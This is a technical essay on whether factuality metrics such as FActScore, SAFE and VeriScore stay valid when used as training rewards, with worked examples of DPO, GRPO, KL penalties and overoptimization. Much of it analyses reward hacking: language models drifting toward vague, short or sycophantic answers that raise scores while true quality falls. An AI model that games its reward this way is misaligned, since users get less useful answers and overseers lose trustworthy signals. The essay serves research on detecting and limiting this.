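# Whether Factuality Metrics Stay Valid When Language Models Are Trained Against Them

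## How factuality metrics score text and become training rewards

A factuality metric is an automatic procedure that scores how much of a text is true, or at least supported by evidence. Researchers built current metrics to evaluate large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which often mix correct statements with invented ones in fluent prose. People can check this prose by hand, but that is slow and expensive. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) reports paying about $4 for each biography its annotators checked. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an automatic version of the same check costs about two cents and takes about forty seconds.

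At that price, developers can also use a metric's score as a reward, a number that training is meant to raise. Training then changes the text the metric scores, because the model shifts toward whatever scores highly.

### One biography, claim by claim

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the scoring with a short, error-ridden biography of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. It gives his birth as 1951 in Paris, calls him a flutist, mentions a performance at the Sydney Opera House, calls his collaborator Lang Lang a violinist, and puts the start of his musical career at age ten.

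First a language model splits the text into claims, each a single checkable statement, such as the six just listed. The metric then retrieves evidence for each claim from Wikipedia or a search engine, and a second model, the judge, decides whether the evidence supports it. The judge accepts the claim about Paris. It rejects the birth year (it should be 1955), the flute, the violin (Lang Lang is a pianist) and the late start (Ma was performing as a small child). Ma may well have played at the opera house, but if the retrieved passages never mention it, the claim counts as unsupported, just as a false claim would.

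The last step is a division:

factual precision = supported claims ÷ claims made

The score here is one in six, or 0.17. If the retrieval step happens to find a page about the concert, the score doubles to 0.33 with no change in the text.

Min and colleagues' scoring assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these assumptions roughly hold there, but their annotators still needed a third label, "irrelevant". For example, one sentence in a biography of Ylona Garcia names three television shows she appeared in, and it was split into eight claims. Four were supported, two were unsupported, and two were irrelevant. The irrelevant claims were only that the shows in the unsupported claims were TV shows, which told the reader nothing about Garcia.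 The published percentages work out only if irrelevant claims stay in the denominator, so the sentence scores 4 out of 8. The automatic judge can only label claims true or false, so it would have to count "this is a TV show" as true.

### Three metrics and what they check

FActScore, introduced by Min and colleagues, extracts every statement in a generated biography and checks each against the subject's Wikipedia article. Both steps cause problems for text other than biographies of famous people. Zhao and colleagues give the example of the actor Lanny Flaherty, whose generated biography correctly names the director of one of his films. The director is listed on the film's Wikipedia page but not on Flaherty's, so FActScore marks a true claim as unsupported. Extraction can also remove a claim's context, so that "the film" could refer to any film.

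SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, splits text into claims the way FActScore does, but also rewrites each claim to stand alone and removes claims that are irrelevant to the question. It checks the remaining claims using Google Search instead of Wikipedia, with five queries per claim by default. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE took 28 minutes and cost about 49 cents per answer when the steps ran one after another.

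In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) criticize both earlier metrics because much of what a chatbot writes, such as advice, opinion, metaphor and hypothetical examples, cannot be checked as true or false. SAFE extracted claims such as "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it, and uses neighboring sentences to resolve pronouns. It then uses each claim as a single Google query and gives the judge up to ten results. Three raters compared claim lists from the two methods and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. Both methods report F1@K, which combines factual precision with a recall figure that counts K supported claims as complete.

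Song and colleagues also dropped SAFE's relevance check. When they ran SAFE's extraction on five texts, the check removed 11% of 211 claims, and more than half of the removed claims were relevant. Zhao and colleagues left the check out of their own metric too. Both teams added that they had not seen models produce the wholly irrelevant statements the check was meant to catch. Omitting it seems reasonable for the models they looked at, but doing so builds in the assumption that any other model being scored won't produce such statements either.

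A factuality score can depend as much on the choice of evidence as on the choice of claims. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), re-checking biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article lowered precision by about twenty points for methods that write long answers. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) scored the same paragraphs on scientific topics with VeriScore and with an open version of FActScore that used survey papers as its source. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.22. The researchers attribute this mostly to the difference in evidence, though the two scores also handle length differently.

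The same metric can also use different models as the judge. For VeriScore, Song and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) used GPT-5. A validation figure therefore applies to a particular combination of extractor, evidence and judge.

### Validation against human labels

To validate a metric, researchers have people label the same claims or answers that the metric scores, and then compare the results. They can compare claim by claim and report how often the metric and people agree. They can also compare totals, checking whether the metric gives each model about the same score as people would, or at least ranks the models in the same order. A metric can do well on one comparison and poorly on the other. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), which reviews this literature, recounts the argument behind a 2022 benchmark called TRUE that metrics should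 be tested on whether they can tell good from bad on individual examples, rather than on correlation across whole systems.

The original FActScore study shows why the distinction matters. Min and colleagues asked the commercial systems InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI for biographies of 183 people. Of the three, only PerplexityAI could search the web. Annotators checked every claim against Wikipedia and labeled it. Two people independently labeled a tenth of the data and agreed on 96%, 90% and 88% of the labels for the three systems, respectively. The researchers then tried several automatic judges. One of the two best combined a small Llama model with a check based on word probabilities, and passed a claim only if both did. The other was ChatGPT with retrieved passages. The F1 columns show how well each judge identified individual unsupported claims, where 100 is perfect.

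| Writer of the biographies | Human score | Llama judge's score | ChatGPT judge's score | Llama judge, F1 | ChatGPT judge, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 | 41.1 | 47.6 | 83.2 | 87.5 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 58.7 | 65.1 | 70.5 | 80.2 |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5 | 61.6 | 72.3 | 53.3 | 65.8 |

The study's headline error rate of below 2% holds only when the best judge is chosen separately for each of the three systems being scored. The Llama judge's scores were within two points for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but ten points too low for PerplexityAI. Both judges ranked the three systems correctly.

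ChatGPT was the better judge of individual claims on every row, but it gave the worse totals on the first two. Most of its mistakes were false accepts (claims it passed that people had marked unsupported), which all raise the score. The Llama judge made more mistakes, but its false accepts and false rejects (supported claims that it failed) roughly cancelled out. Cancellation is fine for ranking systems over hundreds of biographies, but it is much less reassuring in training, where the score is used to decide which of two answers to the same prompt is better.

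Accuracy on single claims also fell steeply from the first row to the last. Some of that fall is an artifact, because unsupported claims are rarer in PerplexityAI's text and a high F1 is harder to get on a rare class. Marking every claim unsupported would give F1 scores of 71, 58 and 31. But the best judge also depended on which model wrote the text, and Min and colleagues suggested that future work study how the kind of text a model generates affects the estimator.

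Newer judges are far stronger models than the ones behind these figures, but their agreement with people has not risen to match. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), the small model gpt-5-nano agreed with two graduate students on 76.5% and 77% of 200 claims from the FActScore data, while the students agreed with each other on 73%. The judge is therefore on a par with a person, though 73% agreement between people is not a high standard. Zhao and colleagues let three annotators search the whole internet and took the majority view on 786 biography claims. SAFE matched that view 84% of the time and FActScore 70%, largely because FActScore rejects true claims that the subject's Wikipedia page omits. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a model judge and human researchers agreed 69% of the time on whether sources fully supported a claim, and the judge was more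 lenient in 85% of the disagreements.

Some metrics are used in training with weaker evidence than this. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested its factuality reward by ranking model answers by the number of errors it detected and comparing that order with a ranking from human annotations. The rank correlation, Kendall's τ, was 0.34, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. This was the highest of the six variants tested.

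In all of these checks, the human labels show how the judge behaves on text from models that were not trained against it. Min and colleagues took their text from commercial systems that had not been trained to score well on FActScore, which did not yet exist. The 200 claims labeled in 2026 come from the same data. Song and colleagues likewise validated VeriScore's judge on claims from models that had never been trained with VeriScore as a reward.

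### From score to reward

The model being trained is called the policy, and it is a distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The base model is the same model before this training starts. A factuality score can affect the policy in two ways.

The first is preference tuning. Developers sample several answers to each prompt from the base model, score them, and form pairs in which the higher-scoring answer is the winner. Tian and colleagues proposed this method for factuality, and Lin and colleagues used it in a pilot study. A Llama 2 model wrote ten biographies for each of 495 people, FActScore scored them, and the researchers compared all 45 pairs per person, discarding ties. This produced at most 22,275 pairs without any human labels.

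Direct preference optimization, or DPO, then trains on the pairs. For a prompt *x* with winner *y*⁺ and loser *y*⁻, the loss to minimize, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define it, is

−log σ( β log[π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π_ref(*y*⁺|*x*)] − β log[π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π_ref(*y*⁻|*x*)] )

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the policy gives to an answer, π_ref is the same quantity for the base model, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the winner gains probability relative to the loser, with each measured against its probability under the base model. The loss does not depend on how far apart their scores were. A biography scoring 0.61 counts as the winner whether the other scores 0.60 or 0.20, so a single wrong verdict by the judge can decide a close pair. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026)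 guards against this in its DPO runs by requiring a gap of more than 0.1 in factual precision.

The second route is online reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes new answers throughout training and the metric scores them. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four biographies of the same person score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first biography more likely and the last less likely, and gets no signal from the middle two. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, used groups of 64 answers. Chen and colleagues use a version that subtracts the average but does not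 divide by the standard deviation, and their reward is based partly on a faster version of VeriScore.

The two routes expose the metric to different text. In the DPO recipe, the metric scores only answers written by the base model, which are probably similar to the text used to validate the metric. In online training, it scores the output of a policy that has already changed in response to its earlier scores. DeepSeekMath, which used a learned reward model, notes that an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy, and experiments with retraining it on fresh samples during training.

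Behind both routes lies the same standard objective. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The prompt *x* comes from the training set, and *y* is the policy's answer. The reward *r*(*x*, *y*) is the metric's score for that answer, such as its factual precision, and E is the average over prompts and answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the base model. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the base model, averaged over the policy's answers, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

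Lin and colleagues set β to 0.1, so an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the base model receives a penalty of about 0.23, while the precision score ranges from 0 to 1. Rafailov and colleagues show that the optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(*r*/β) and then rescales. If one answer scores 0.2 higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 7 when β is 0.1 and nearly 150 when β is 0.04. The factor is the same whether the extra 0.2 comes from better facts or a lenient judge.

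Rafailov and colleagues justify the KL penalty partly because it keeps the policy near the text on which the reward is accurate. This assumes that the reward is less accurate on text further away. How quickly accuracy falls depends on the metric, and how far the policy moves depends on β, the weight on the penalty. Some developers now set β to zero. *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025), for example, removes the penalty from its GRPO recipe to encourage exploration in an agent that answers questions about code. With or without the penalty, the human labels used to validate the metric apply to text from before training, while the scores that developers report afterwards apply to text from the new policy, so it is an open question whether the validation still holds after training.

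## Why agreement with people can fail once a metric is optimized

How often a metric agrees with people depends on both the metric and the text being scored. Suppose a judge agrees with annotators on 90% of specific claims and 30% of vague ones. If one claim in twenty is vague, overall agreement is 87%. If training raises the share of vague claims to half, agreement drops to 60%, even though the judge has not changed.

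Real judges also vary with the model they evaluate, as the Llama judge did between InstructGPT's biographies and PerplexityAI's. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers used as training rewards, reports a steeper drop. One checker that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong responses at first, but only 17% of those written by a stronger model. Almost every error rate in the survey was measured on a fixed set of outputs.

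The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is too simple a rule for training on factuality metrics. Some optimization against an imperfect metric usually helps, and the adage doesn't specify when it stops helping. A short derivation is a better guide.

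### How true quality responds to optimization

Take a single prompt. Let *M*(*y*) be the metric's score for an answer *y*, and let *H*(*y*) be its true value, meaning the score a careful reader would give after weighing both accuracy and usefulness. Write λ for 1/β, so that a large λ means a weak KL penalty. In this notation, the optimal policy that Rafailov and colleagues derived is

π_λ(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) · e^(λ*M*(*y*)) / *Z*(λ)

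*Z*(λ) is the base model's average of e^(λ*M*), which makes the probabilities add up to one. At λ = 0 the policy is the base model. Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to λ gives

d log π_λ(*y*) / dλ = *M*(*y*) − E_λ[*M*]

where E_λ is the average over the policy's answers at that λ. An answer gains probability exactly when it scores above the policy's current average. Multiplying both sides by π_λ(*y*)*H*(*y*) and summing over answers gives the rate at which average true value changes:

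dE_λ[*H*] / dλ = E_λ[*MH*] − E_λ[*M*] · E_λ[*H*] = Cov_λ(*M*, *H*)

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this identity to explain why training on human preferences can make models more likely to endorse a user's false beliefs. True value *H* rises as long as its covariance with the metric *M* is positive across the policy's current answers, and it falls once the covariance turns negative. Replacing *H* with *M* in the identity turns the covariance into a variance, which is never negative. The average metric score therefore goes up whatever happens to *H*, so a rising reward curve is no evidence about *H*.

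Training depends on the covariance between metric scores and true values across answers to the same prompt, but validation studies often pool prompts or compare whole systems, which can reverse the sign. Suppose a model writes two equally likely biographies of a famous person, with metric scores of 0.95 and 0.85 and true values of 0.85 and 0.95. For an obscure person, the scores are 0.45 and 0.35 and the true values are 0.35 and 0.45. The correlation across all four biographies is 0.92, because the famous person is easier to write about, which raises both the scores and the true values. For each person alone, the correlation is −1. Training can only shift the model between biographies of the same person, and here it would shift it toward the worse one every time. A metric that ranks whole systems correctly, as FActScore did, can fail in the same way.

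Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the sign predicts behavior. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models (models trained to predict which answers people prefer). On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. They then used best-of-*n* selection, which samples *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. As *n* grew, agreement with the mistake became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the identity predicts.

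### A worked example

Training against a metric can go wrong even when the metric correlates fairly well with human judgments. In a hypothetical example, a model answers a question in one of three ways.

| Answer | Base probability | Metric score *M* | True value *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer with several errors | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Careful, detailed answer | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| One vague true sentence | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

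The metric correctly gives the vague sentence a factual precision of 1.00, because the sentence's only claim is true, but a reader learns almost nothing from it. Under the base model, the metric score and the true value both average about 0.68, and their correlation is 0.65.

At λ = 10 (β = 0.1, the value Lin and colleagues used), reweighting multiplies the three probabilities by e^6, e^8.5 and e^10. Dividing by the common factor e^6 gives weights of 0.70, 0.28 × 12.18 = 3.41 and 0.02 × 54.60 = 1.09. These sum to 5.20, so the new probabilities are 0.13, 0.66 and 0.21. The average true value is 0.13 × 0.60 + 0.66 × 0.90 + 0.21 × 0.20, or about 0.71. The same calculation for other values of λ gives the following.

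| λ | β | Ordinary | Careful | Vague | Mean metric score | Mean true value | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (base model) | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.71 | −0.38 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.49 | −0.94 |

At first, careful answers mostly replace ordinary ones, and both columns of averages rise. True value peaks near λ = 6.7, where the covariance crosses zero. Past that point, the vague sentence starts to replace the careful answer, and each further gain in the metric lowers true value. With no KL penalty and training run to its limit, only the vague sentence remains, which has a perfect score and a true value of 0.20.

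The policy does not have to move far from the base model for this to happen. Its KL divergence from that model is about 0.4 at the peak and 2.1 at λ = 20, and the latter is roughly the divergence that best-of-21 selection produces. A small validation study could also miss the problem, since a random sample of 50 base-model answers has a 36% chance of containing no vague sentences.

Selecting the highest-scoring of several samples, without any training, has the same problem. Average true value falls from 0.77 for best-of-4 to 0.71 for best-of-16 and 0.39 for best-of-64. Best-of-4 does better than any value of λ because it uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't matter how far the vague sentence outscores the others.

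### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in language models. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, by best-of-*n* or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score. All of the models came from the GPT-3 family, so the numbers are dated, but the design is still standard.

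The curves depend on *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Taking the starting policy's gold score as zero, the researchers fitted

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* · *d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* · log *d*)

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b*, and the reinforcement learning curve at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1). Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6. They then ran the experiment up to *n* = 60,000, a divergence of about 10, and the formula held.

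Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, so the gold score peaked higher. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with five times as many parameters gained less from optimization but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for a similar effect, so a safe KL limit for one method does not carry over to the other.

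The KL penalty raised the proxy score reached at a given divergence but did not improve the gold score, so its effect was much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. The next section describes a similar ablation for a factuality reward called Binary RAR.

Later work extends the result to other training methods and newer models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, with quality measured by GPT-4-judged win rates. Preference tuning without a separate reward model therefore does not avoid the problem.

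*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons used for each proxy from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and both forms imply quickly diminishing returns. Under the square-root form, increasing the comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the predicted term by only about a quarter.

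True reward need not rise and then fall as a metric is optimized. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes cases where it improves throughout, declines from the start, or declines before improving. The paper calls the point where true reward stops rising and starts to fall the "hacking threshold". None of these studies used a factuality metric, and a judge that looks up evidence may have a quite different threshold from a learned reward model.

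### Noise, omitted qualities and rare answers

Random noise is the mildest cause of disappointment. Suppose the metric equals true value plus independent, normally distributed noise *Z* with an average of zero. For answers with metric score *m*, Gao and colleagues give the expected true value as

E[*H* | *M* = *m*] = E[*H*] + (*m* − E[*M*]) · Var(*H*) / (Var(*H*) + Var(*Z*))

If noise makes up a third of the metric's variance, two thirds of any gain in the score is real. Khalaf and colleagues call the rest the winner's curse, because choosing the highest score tends to mean choosing an overestimate. This kind of noise inflates reported gains but never lowers quality.

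Experiments with right-or-wrong rewards mostly find that models can tolerate random errors. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, such errors multiply the learning signal by one minus the sum of the false accept and false reject rates. A judge that passes 20% of false answers and fails 10% of true ones would leave 70% of the signal. One model in the survey scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of the questions flipped, compared with 76% with clean rewards. Another model collapsed with 30% flipped, so this tolerance is unreliable. Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are much more dangerous, as a later section on judges' mistakes explains.

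Noise can also make a metric's correlation with quality fall while average quality rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyze the case where quality and error are both normally distributed and may depend on each other. As the score required for selection rises, the correlation between metric and quality among the selected items shrinks to zero, but their average quality keeps rising if quality varies more than error does. They call this benign. The loss of correlation that researchers have seen in translation metrics after optimization is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that quality fell.

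Omitted qualities can do harm even when the judge is perfect. Let *A* be the true accuracy of an answer and *C* its coverage (how much of what a useful answer should contain it does contain), and suppose that readers value *A* + *wC*, where *w* is the weight they put on coverage. If the metric measures accuracy without error, the covariance that drives training is

Cov(*M*, *H*) = Var(*A*) + *w* · Cov(*A*, *C*)

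This is negative whenever accurate answers leave out enough of what readers want. A stronger judge or better search results will not change that, because the problem is what the metric counts. The vague sentence in the worked example is a failure of this type, and training pushes models toward it because its factual precision is nearly perfect.

The vague sentence is also harmful because it is rare. At 2% of answers, it hardly affects the initial correlation, but its high score keeps multiplying its probability as λ grows. If *M* and *H* were jointly normal, their covariance would stay the same at every λ, and a positive initial covariance would guarantee steady improvement in *H*. Failure requires the relationship between *M* and *H* to bend near the top of the scale, where validation data are scarcest. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their curves to this effect, since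 optimization moves the policy's answers outside the range on which the proxy was trained.

### Heavy-tailed errors

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome of optimizing a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the goal and the measure, meaning how often very large errors occur. The paper distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm.

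Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty does not protect against such errors when they are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows. A policy can then have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model, while its true quality is no better than before.

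A policy can raise its average reward while staying close to the base model by very occasionally producing answers with enormous scores. Suppose that the chance of a reward above *t* is 1/*t*². The base model then gives answers with rewards above 1,000 once in a million attempts. A policy that gives them 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 20, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. A policy that gives answers with rewards above 100,000 once in ten thousand attempts also raises its average by about 20, but at a divergence of only about 0.001. Since 99.99% of its answers still have rewards in the ordinary range, typical quality hardly changes.

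Factual precision cannot fail in this way, because it never exceeds 1. This limit also means that the reweighted policy can raise an answer's probability by at most a factor of e^(λ(1 − E[*M*])), where E[*M*] is the base model's average score. For an average of 0.68, that factor is about 25 at β = 0.1 and about 3,100 at β = 0.04. An answer that the base model gives once in a million attempts would stay rare in both cases. This is an advantage over unbounded rewards, though the worked example obeys the same cap and still loses quality. Developers lose this protection if they add unbounded terms to a factuality score or set β to zero.

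Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without bound. This can fail when the error is not independent of quality. In their counterexample, the error averages zero at every level of quality but is large for middling answers and absent for very good or very bad ones. Selecting for ever higher scores then drives quality back to the average, because the highest scores come from middling answers with large positive errors. A factuality judge that is reliable on precise claims and erratic on loosely worded ones would behave much like this.

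Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, scoring thousands of random or model-written texts and then searching for texts with unusually high rewards. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. If a policy produced the highest-scoring text 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of more than 13, a very small gain for so much divergence. Light tails alone do not explain why Gao and colleagues' curves decline. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that error and quality were not independent, so the answers with the largest errors were also bad answers. They say OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails.

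### Why mild optimization can be safe

The identity implies that a small enough λ improves true value if the metric and true value have a positive covariance under the base model, averaged over prompts. In the worked example, true value initially rises by about 0.012 per unit of λ. At λ = 10, true value is past its peak but still higher than under the base model.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives a lower bound on the improvement. Let *r* be the correlation under the base model, and measure the gains in metric score and true value, Δ*M* and Δ*H*, in base-model standard deviations. Then

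Δ*H* ≥ *r* · Δ*M* − √(1 − *r*²) · √(χ² − Δ*M*²)

Here χ², the average of (π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*) − 1)² under the base model, is another measure of how far the policy has moved. The first term is the gain expected from the correlation. The second is the largest possible loss from changes that the metric does not detect. Under gentle optimization, χ² and Δ*M*² are almost equal, so the possible loss is tiny. Under strong optimization, χ² grows much faster than Δ*M*².

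In the worked example, χ² is 0.56 at λ = 5, and the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.05 in true value. At λ = 20, χ² is 16.7, and the bound allows a loss of up to 0.19. The true value changes by exactly these amounts because the example has only three kinds of answer, which makes any outcome better than the worst case impossible. Real policies may do better than the bound.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a reasonable proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under a base policy. Its training method penalizes χ² divergence from that policy instead of the usual KL divergence. In simulations of traffic, pandemic control and blood glucose, and in training a language model on a learned reward, unrestrained optimization broke the correlation and left the policy worse than it was at the start. The χ² penalty prevented this and tended to work across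 a wider range of penalty weights than the KL penalty.

Aouad and colleagues' result suggests how mild optimization should be. In their model, the useful KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to learn the reward, and diverging further brings no extra benefit and risks harm. Factuality judges rarely learn from such comparisons, so the formula does not transfer directly, but it would be odd to allow a large divergence for a metric validated on 200 labeled claims.

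### What theory leaves to measurement

None of these results gives the covariance. Measuring it requires human judgments of both the usefulness and truth of several answers to the same prompt. The identity also describes an ideal optimum, reached separately for each prompt. An actual training run stops before reaching that optimum and shares parameters across prompts, so the theory cannot predict the step at which quality will start to fall.

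Rising reward in training logs does not establish that answers are becoming more correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies training with a fixed checker that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Reward rises as the checker accepts more answers, but correctness falls if the share of accepted answers that are wrong grows enough to outweigh the increase in acceptances. For example, if acceptance rises from 60% to 70% of all answers while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 10% to 25%, correct answers fall from 54% to 52.5% of the total.

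Moya and colleagues compare a world where every accepted answer is correct with one where some are wrong. The checker gives the same verdicts in both, so the prompts, answers, rewards and gradients have the same distribution, and no monitor limited to this record can distinguish the two worlds. Outside audits of accepted answers can distinguish them, and the researchers used a limited number of these audits to reduce accepted errors and raise correctness in a language model.

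*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) proposes reporting both the metric score and an independent assessment, before and after training. If the two are on the same scale, the gap between them is how much the metric overrates the policy, and subtracting the base model's gap gives the part that training added. In the worked example, the gap is nearly zero for the base model, 0.04 at λ = 5, 0.14 at λ = 10 and 0.45 at λ = 20.

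In principle, labels on base-model answers could predict all of this in advance. Shapira and colleagues show that the total change in true value equals the base model's covariance between *H* and e^(λ*M*), divided by *Z*(λ). In practice, the exponential makes the estimate depend almost entirely on a few answers. At λ = 20, each vague sentence in the worked example counts about 3,000 times as much as an ordinary answer. A sample of 200 labeled base-model answers would contain about four vague sentences, compared with about 117 in a sample of the same size from the trained policy.

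## Shorter answers and refusals

A model can raise its factual precision without learning anything new by omitting its lowest-confidence claims. Readers often want this. But precision does not fall when an answer omits something true, so training on precision alone does not limit how much a model leaves out.

Suppose a model could make ten claims in answer to a question, whose probabilities of being correct are 0.98, 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. It adds claims to its answer in order, from most to least likely to be correct.

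| Claims stated | Chance that the last one is right | Expected right claims | Expected precision | F1@10 | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.178 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.93 | 0.97 | 0.322 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2.83 | 0.94 | 0.435 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 3.63 | 0.91 | 0.519 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 4.33 | 0.87 | 0.577 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 4.93 | 0.82 | 0.616 | 0.28 |
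| 7 | 0.5 | 5.43 | 0.78 | 0.639 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 5.83 | 0.73 | 0.648 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 6.13 | 0.68 | 0.645 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 6.33 | 0.63 | 0.633 | 0.003 |

Stating all ten claims gives an expected precision of 0.63, while stating only one gives 0.98. Adding even the second claim, which is 95% likely to be right, lowers the score. Expected precision falls with length only because some claims are more likely to be right than others. If all ten had a 0.7 chance of being right, it would be 0.7 at any length. The values in the last column, which assume that errors are independent, would still fall with length.

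A refusal makes no claims, so its precision is zero divided by zero, and developers have to pick a value. The original FActScore penalizes answers with fewer than ten facts. Lin and colleagues reported their scores without this penalty because they assumed a separate test of instruction following would catch answers with too little information.

Brevity can affect a comparison even when no model has been trained on the metric. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) used a GPT-5.1 judge to score how well the retrieved documents supported 50 concise and 50 verbose answers. The concise answers scored higher, but the order reversed when the researchers adjusted for length.

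### F1@K

The usual remedy is to add a recall figure. True recall is hard to measure because nobody can list everything that an ideal answer should contain. As *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains, Wei and colleagues therefore let a fixed number K stand in for that list in the SAFE paper. For an answer with *n* claims, of which *S* are supported, precision is *S* / *n*, and

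recall@K = min(*S* / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 · precision · recall@K / (precision + recall@K)

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) spells out the remaining case: an answer with no supported claims scores zero, so a refusal earns nothing.

As long as *S* is no larger than K, the formula simplifies to 2*S* / (*n* + K). With K = 10, the example peaks at eight claims, with a score of 0.648. Adding a claim that has a chance *p* of being right changes the expected score from 2*S* / (*n* + K) to 2(*S* + *p*) / (*n* + K + 1). This is an increase exactly when

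*p* > *S* / (*n* + K)

The right-hand side is half the current F1@K. After seven claims the score is 0.639, so the threshold is about 0.32. The eighth claim has a 0.4 chance of being right, which exceeds the threshold, but the ninth, at 0.3, does not.

F1@K cannot exceed 1, so the bar for adding a claim never rises above 0.5. Until a response has K supported claims, the metric therefore favors adding any claim that is more likely right than wrong, and some that are more likely wrong. The bar is lower for weaker models, which is a poor incentive because they make the most mistakes. For example, a model with an F1@K of 0.4 gains from any claim with more than a 20% chance of being right.

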